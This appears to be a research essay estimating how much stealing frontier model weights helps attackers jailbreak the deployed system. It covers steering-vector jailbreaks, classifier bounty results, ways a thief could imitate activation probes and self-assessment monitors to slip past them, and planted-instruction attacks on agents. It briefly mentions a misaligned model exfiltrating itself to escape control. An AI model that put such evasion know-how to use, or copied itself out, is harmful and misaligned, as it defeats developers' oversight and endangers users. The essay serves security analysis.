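Suppose a thief has found a vector that stops the stolen copy from refusing when it is added to the copy's activations. To use this against the deployed model, the thief needs a text that has much the same effect. Such a text may be hard to find or may not exist. Activations can vary continuously, but text is made of tokens from a fixed list. A list of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ different strings of 20 tokens, which is far too many to test. These strings still produce only a finite set of activations, and it's possible that none of them is close to the one the thief wants.

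In the ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested how closely text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector. Akar used open models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested two vectors for each, one that makes the model answer in German and one that suppresses refusal. Akar used the model's weights to search for each text, but the finished text can be used without access to the model's internals.

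The added texts reproduced the effect of the German vector almost perfectly. With them, the four models answered 30 English prompts in German between 87 and 100 per cent of the time. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 87 per cent with the text and 90 per cent with the vector itself.

The vector against refusal was much harder to reproduce with text. In the same model, adding the vector directly led to harmful answers to 50 per cent of 22 harmful requests, compared with 27 per cent for the added texts. With the texts, 91 per cent of answers contained no stock refusal phrases, but most of those answers still gave no harmful help. Akar also notes that a text can closely match the intended activations and still fail as a jailbreak.

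Knowing the vector didn't clearly help, either. In Gemma, the search that aimed at the vector succeeded on 6 of the 22 requests, while an ordinary gradient search that ignored it succeeded on 3. In Qwen3-1.7B, the ordinary search succeeded on 11 and the search that aimed at the vector on 9. These differences are too small to favour either method.

The restriction to real tokens explains part of the difficulty. In a further test on German, Akar allowed arbitrary vectors as input. With a weaker version of the German vector as the goal, this raised the success rate in Gemma from 53 to 97 per cent. But when Akar replaced each of these vectors with the nearest real token, the text never produced a German answer. A thief would face the same restriction, because nobody can type an arbitrary vector into a chat window.

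In one respect, the thesis supports the view that exact weights matter. It also describes a search for single texts that would suppress refusal across many requests, and a test of those texts on related models. The table shows how often the texts led to harmful answers on the 22 requests used in the search.

| Model the text was built on | Success on that model (%) | Success on related models (%) |
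|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.5 | 9.1 on Gemma-1.1-2B, 0 on Gemma-2-9B |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5 | 31.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 9.1 on Qwen3-4B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4 | 4.5 on Llama-3.2-1B |

With no added text, the four main models gave harmful answers to 5 to 14 per cent of such requests, so most of the transferred texts did little or nothing. An attacker who had developed the texts on a model related to the target would have lost most of the benefit, whereas one with the exact weights would have kept it. However, the samples are small, and these models had no safeguards beyond their own training.

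### Safeguards that the weights don't contain

The main model's weights don't contain everything in a deployed system, which can also include hidden instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, separate classifiers, limits on how many requests an account can send, and staff who investigate suspicious use.

Hidden instructions can change the model's behaviour a great deal, as Llama-2 7B's default system prompt did in Arditi and colleagues' tests. A thief who tested attacks without the right instructions could badly misjudge how well those attacks would work. The developer can also update the deployed model after the theft, and even a small change might block the thief's attacks, as it did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

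Classifiers are probably the most important of these safeguards for the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), originally used one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that people could get past this version by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. So they replaced the first classifier with one that reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it.

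They paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that works for most questions in a dangerous field. The targets were eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of these questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
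|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The order of the last three systems is uncertain because there were so few successes. One success in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate for the oldest system. The rewards and questions also changed over time, and the systems protected different Claude models. Outside the paid programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third system, but only with substantial effort. Still, attackers with no internal access needed tens of thousands of attempts per success against every version.

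A thief with the main model's weights could make that many attempts in private, but those attempts would test only the main model. Cunningham and colleagues say the original research found the classifiers to be the main factor in how well the whole system resists attack. If so, even a thief who understood the main model perfectly would still know little about the classifiers. One exception is a thief who also took the model that the classifier was built from. For the latest system, that was Claude Haiku 4.5. A copy of it would be closely related to the classifier but would lack the training that taught the classifier what to block.

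The developer also has every part of the system and can look for weaknesses first. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026. The system was meant to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and the company compared the two on its classifiers for biological weapons. A thief would be looking for weaknesses that such tests had missed or that the developer had not yet fixed.

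### Safeguards that read activations

The exact weights become more useful when a safeguard depends on the model's own activations. The latest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe does this. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and begins with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations as it writes. At each token, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

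$$p = \sigma(W \cdot \psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ contains the activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The system smooths the scores over successive tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

In a test on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, so if the two disagreed equally strongly, the probe's result would prevail. The system would have refused about one request in 2,000.

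Probes are attractive to developers because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Probes also make different mistakes from separate classifiers, so combining the two caught more jailbreaks than either did alone.

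With the exact weights, a thief could compute $\psi$ for any exchange, which someone with only a proxy can't do. The thief would lack $W$ and $b$, but could train a substitute probe on other examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. If the substitute agreed with the real probe, the thief could predict in private which exchanges the system would let through. This would help at both stages of the system, because the probe decides which exchanges the separate classifier examines and then contributes more than half of the final score.

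Nobody seems to have tested how closely a substitute probe would agree with the real one. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions computed from different languages were nearly parallel, which suggests that probes trained on different examples could be similar. Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that control refusal, so two probes could also work well despite being different. The attacker would have to keep the activations looking harmless while the model wrote something harmful and useful, which may be difficult. Because a probe is small, a developer could replace it regularly without retraining the model.

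Another safeguard uses the whole model as the monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to report whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

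Anthropic has Fable 5 assess its own conversations, so someone who stole the model would also have the monitor. The thief wouldn't know the exact instruction used for the assessment or how Anthropic acts on the results, but could try similar instructions and learn roughly which conversations would attract attention. An imitation of Fable 5 might give a rougher idea. Anthropic also uses other classifiers, which could still catch a conversation that self-assessment missed.

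Developers have a reason to rely more on internal monitoring in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

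These monitors are mainly for catching misbehaviour by the model itself, so wider use of them doesn't directly help someone writing jailbreaks. But the more a developer's defences depend on activations, the more of them a thief can study with the weights. Access to the activations would also help the thief practise evading the monitors.

### The comparison that would test premise 5

None of the studies described so far compares attacks on the same deployed frontier system using stolen weights, a proxy and black-box access. Hofer and colleagues compared searches with and without the weights on a small open model. Angell and colleagues studied proxies but did not test attacks that used the target's weights. Che and colleagues compared attacks through text inputs with attacks that tamper with the model. Outside researchers can't run the full comparison on a closed model, because they don't have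 its weights.

Researchers could run a safe version of the experiment on open models. One team would choose an open model as the target and put it behind an interface that returns only text, with hidden instructions, a separate classifier and a probe. Che and colleagues' approach of testing many versions of one model with the same attacks would be a good starting point, with a harmless subject in place of hazardous biology. For example, the team could train the target to refuse questions about chess, and other teams could train the possible proxies to do the same using their own examples, much as developers train models on their own refusal policies.

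Separate groups of attackers would then try to get chess answers from the target. One group would have the target's exact weights, but not its hidden instructions, classifier or probe. The other groups would have an unrelated open model, an imitation trained on the target's answers, or only the interface. Every group would get the same computing budget and the same number of attempts on the deployed system. A chess program could check the answers, which would avoid the errors of AI judges.

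Running the experiment with the probe on and off would show whether safeguards that read activations make the weights more useful. If $S_w$ is the success rate with the weights and $S_p$ is the rate with the best proxy, the effect of the probe is

$$(S_w - S_p)_{\text{probe on}} - (S_w - S_p)_{\text{probe off}}$$

A positive result would mean that the probe had increased the advantage of having the weights, even if every group's success rate fell. The experiment would need to be fairly large, because reliably distinguishing a 20 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one takes about 290 independent questions per group, and measuring the probe's effect would take more.

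A model's refusal to discuss chess might be easier to get around than its refusal to help with weapons, and small open models are less well defended than the leading closed ones. A developer could address the difference in defenses by running the same experiment on its own closed model, with staff acting as the thief, and publishing only the success rates.

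## The marginal attack value of theft

So far, the marginal attack value of theft has meant the success rate with the stolen weights minus the success rate with the best alternative, which may be a proxy, black-box search on the public service, or both. Someone deciding whether to steal a model would also care how much a success is worth and how long the weakness will last before the developer fixes it or replaces the model.

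If a working attack is worth $v$ per day, the fuller definition is

$$V = v\,(S_w T_w - S_a T_a)$$

where $S_w$ is the chance of success with the stolen weights, $T_w$ is the number of days the weakness then lasts, and $S_a$ and $T_a$ are the same quantities for the best alternative. The two durations can differ. A thief who tests in private gives the developer no failed attempts to learn from, so the weakness may last longer. A developer who discovers the theft, however, will probably change the model or its safeguards sooner. The formula leaves out the cost of the theft itself, which an attacker would have to subtract.

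### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each attempt on the deployed system has a 2 per cent chance of success with the stolen weights and a 0.1 per cent chance with the best alternative. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is as follows.

| Attempts | With stolen weights (%) | With best alternative (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
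|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| 100 | 87 | 10 | 77 |
| 1,000 | almost 100 | 63 | 37 |
| 5,000 | almost 100 | 99 | 1 |

The advantage of having the weights peaks at about 160 attempts and almost disappears by 5,000, so an attacker who can keep trying without being stopped has little need to steal them.

Suppose a working attack earns $1,000 a day for 30 days, and the attacker can make 100 attempts. Theft then adds about $23,000 to the attacker's expected earnings. If the developer discovers the theft and closes the weakness after 3 days, the thief expects to earn about $2,600, slightly less than the $2,900 an attacker who stole nothing would expect over the full 30 days.

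The table assumes that the thief makes every attempt on the deployed system. A thief could instead test texts on the stolen copy and send the deployed system only one that works. If 80 per cent of the texts that work on the copy also get past the classifiers and other safeguards that the copy lacks, the thief's first live attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, compared with 0.1 per cent for the other attacker. Finding such a text would take about 40 tests on the copy on average, because a 2 per cent success rate on the whole system implies 2.5 per cent on the copy.

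Offline testing therefore matters most when an attacker can make only a few attempts, or when someone is watching for failures.

### When failures are correlated

Real attempts are not independent. For example, a classifier that recognises a dangerous subject will block most rewordings of the same request. In the coding tests described earlier, Gray Swan's first automated attacker beat Claude Opus 5 in only 27 of 40 scenarios, whereas independent attempts at the same average success rate would have beaten it in nearly all of them.

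Correlation between attempts can remove most of the thief's advantage. Suppose the 2 per cent in the example is an average over ten systems, and attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time on one system and never on the other nine. A thief who makes 100 attempts on one of the ten, chosen at random, has a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, instead of 87 per cent. If the best alternative works 1 per cent of the time on the same weak system and never on the others, 100 attempts with it have a 6 per cent chance. The thief's advantage is 4 percentage points, compared with 77 when attempts were independent.

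The thief's advantage can also be permanent. If the target has a weak point that the proxy lacks, an attacker who has only the proxy to practise on may never find it, however many attempts they make. The advantage therefore depends on whether the same obstacles stop both attackers or only the one without the weights.

### Three attackers

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sorts attackers into five levels of capability, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. The value of theft depends on what the attacker wants, as three kinds of attacker illustrate.

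A casual misuser wants help that a chatbot refuses to give, and has little skill or time. RAND expects even the lowest of its security levels to stop most amateurs from stealing weights. Casual misusers mostly try jailbreaks that others have posted, often found on a different model or an older version. This case depends on premise 3, that attacks transfer.

If the posted jailbreaks fail, the casual misuser can download an open model that doesn't refuse. Even a free copy of the stolen weights would hardly help this person attack the deployed model, because finding new attacks takes skill, and anyone with the hardware to run the copy could ask it for help instead. The marginal attack value for them is close to zero, although they could benefit if a more skilled thief published the attacks they found.

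A criminal group might plant instructions in emails or web pages to make companies' AI agents send it money. It can make thousands of attempts on many victims, and losing an account does it little harm. Once it finds a text that works, it can reuse that text until someone fixes the weakness, so it needs to find only one. A good proxy would reduce the number of attempts it has to make where the developer can see them. This case depends on premise 4, that attackers can get a good enough proxy without theft.

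If a company's agent runs on an open model, the group can download that model and doesn't need to steal it. Proxies are much less useful for attacking the best-defended closed models, but a group that only wants money can choose easier victims. Theft would be more valuable to a group that could reach the most profitable victims only through one well-defended model. RAND puts criminal syndicates at the same capability level as malicious insiders, so theft by such a group is plausible if the developer's security is weak.

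A state might prepare a single attack on a system that a rival depends on, such as an agent that manages military supplies. The state can't switch to an easier target, and one failed attempt could reveal the plan. The rival may also run the model on a private network, where the state can't practise. Without stolen weights, its best option would be to practise on a proxy or the public version of the same model, whose developer might notice.

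This case depends on premise 5, that the exact weights add little to a good proxy. In the worked example, the thief had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on the first live attempt, and the other attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance. The real difference could be far smaller, because the 80 per cent figure depends on safeguards that aren't in the main model's weights. A state that can steal the weights might also be able to steal some of those safeguards.

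The cost of theft also deters states less. RAND points out that a state that already has hacking tools and staff pays much less for each further operation than it would starting from scratch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

The state's main difficulty is that the weakness may no longer exist on the day it chooses to attack. For a single attack, this matters more than the daily value $v$. A new version of the model could remove the weakness even if the developer never knew about it, so after a new release the state would have to steal the new weights or hope that the weakness had survived.

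| Attacker | Live attempts available | Best alternative to theft | Premise that matters most | Likely marginal attack value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Few, but failure costs little | A published jailbreak | Attacks transfer (3) | Close to zero |
| Criminal group | Thousands, over many victims | Black-box search, a proxy or an easier victim | Good proxies are available (4) | Usually low |
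| State with one target | One or very few | Practice on a proxy or the public version | Exact weights add little (5) | Possibly high |

### Why universality cuts both ways

The more alike models are, the less stealing one helps a thief attack its own developer's systems, but the more it helps with attacks on other developers' systems, because the stolen model is a better proxy for them. The full marginal value of theft would be the sum of $V$ over every system the thief might attack.

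The stolen model must also be a better proxy than the open models everyone already has. Suppose a thief steals model A and wants to attack another developer's model B. The percentages below are again invented, on the assumption that any attack found on the stolen copy works on the deployed version of A.

| Similarity of the models | Attacks found on an open model that work on A or B (%) | Attacks found on A that work on B (%) | Gain from theft against A (points) | Gain from theft against B (points) |
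|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Moderate | 10 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Very high | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0 |

The thief gains steadily less against A as models become more alike. The gain against B is greatest at intermediate similarity, when A resembles B more than any open model does or is a harder model to practise on. If all models were nearly identical, the thief could use an open one against B just as well.

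Current models may be somewhere in the middle. In Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 transferred well to the other models, while attacks that had beaten an open Qwen model never worked on Opus 4.5. People found the Opus attacks without access to the model's weights, and differences in the models' defences probably explain much of the asymmetry. Still, the results suggest that a stolen copy of a well-defended model would be more useful for developing attacks than the open models in that competition.

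A developer that considered only attacks on its own products would underestimate the harm a theft could do, because some of the harm would fall on competitors and their customers, who have no control over how well the developer guards its weights.

### Other reasons to steal a model

Many thieves would have little interest in attacking the deployed system. RAND emphasises that a thief gets a very expensive capability and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model would also require the training data and the developer's methods, whereas a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

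*Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several motives, some of which Banerjee doubts. Selling public access to a stolen model would probably lose money, because the original developer could run it more cheaply. The weights alone would reveal few of the developer's research methods. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and misuse it, sell it to another government, or publish it for ideological reasons. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model before its release, especially if it speeds up AI research. The list also includes a misaligned model copying itself out to escape its developer's control.

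The list doesn't include attacking the deployed model. This is weak evidence that nobody would steal weights for that purpose, since Banerjee describes the post as hastily written. But nearly all of the listed motives would remain even if thieves could learn everything about how to attack the model from an open one. A thief who wants to run a model needs its capabilities, and an open model with similar representations may be much less capable.

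Research methods are a separate target from the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Protecting the weights doesn't protect the methods, though Banerjee suspects that anyone who stole the weights would probably have taken many of the methods too.

A low marginal attack value would remove only one of the reasons to protect weights. Theft is also harder to undo than a jailbreak, because a developer can block a jailbreak but can't recall a copied file.

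The marginal attack value of theft can also rise when a thief's capabilities stay the same. Suppose attackers succeed 90 per cent of the time with stolen weights and 50 per cent of the time without them, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the developer then blocks most of the attacks that don't need the weights, and the success rate without them falls to 5 per cent, the difference rises to 85 points. Better defences against outsiders therefore make the weights more worth stealing for this purpose. Strong security takes years to build, so a developer should plan for the future value of theft as well as its present value.

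As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know of.

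### Open models with refusals removed

One objection is that people who want to misuse a model no longer need to steal weights, because anyone can remove the refusals from open models, which are nearly as capable as closed ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking abilities and which Anthropic initially gave only to selected defenders.

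Good evidence supports the objection. People now often remove refusals by "abliteration", which builds on Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal directions. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. They include versions of some of the strongest open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, according to the version's creator.

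GLM-5.3 is also very capable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the open model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. For someone who wants help with hacking, using GLM-5.3 is much easier than jailbreaking Claude or stealing its weights.

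The strongest models, however, remain closed, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has consistently found in its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model's hacking ability to a closed model released four months earlier, and its overall ability to one released six months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for GLM-5.3. That model also trailed the leaders in other tests. It completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result that the security firm Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in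 controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

On these estimates, stealing a newly released model gives a misuser a lead of several months. That lead can matter a great deal in hacking, where defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone who had stolen the model in April 2026 could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, about five months before Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3. The lead would be longer for a model stolen before its release, because these estimates compare public release dates.

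The objection is therefore strong for people who want help that an open model can already give, but weak for those who need the most capable model available. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers can use both a weaker open model without safeguards and a stronger closed one. Such attackers could use the open model for anything the closed one refuses, which reduces their need to jailbreak the closed model or steal it.

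Open models are much less useful as a substitute when the attacker's goal is to take over someone else's agent. A model that answers every question still has no access to the victim's money or data. It can help to design an attack, but a more capable model may do that better. In Google DeepMind's tests, agents running on Gemini 4 Argon were much better at attacking Gemini 4 Argon than agents running on leading open models were. A thief who removed the refusals from a stolen frontier model would have a stronger assistant for attacking every deployed system, including the one it came from. That would add to the marginal attack value of theft even if the thief learned nothing from the weights about the model's weaknesses.
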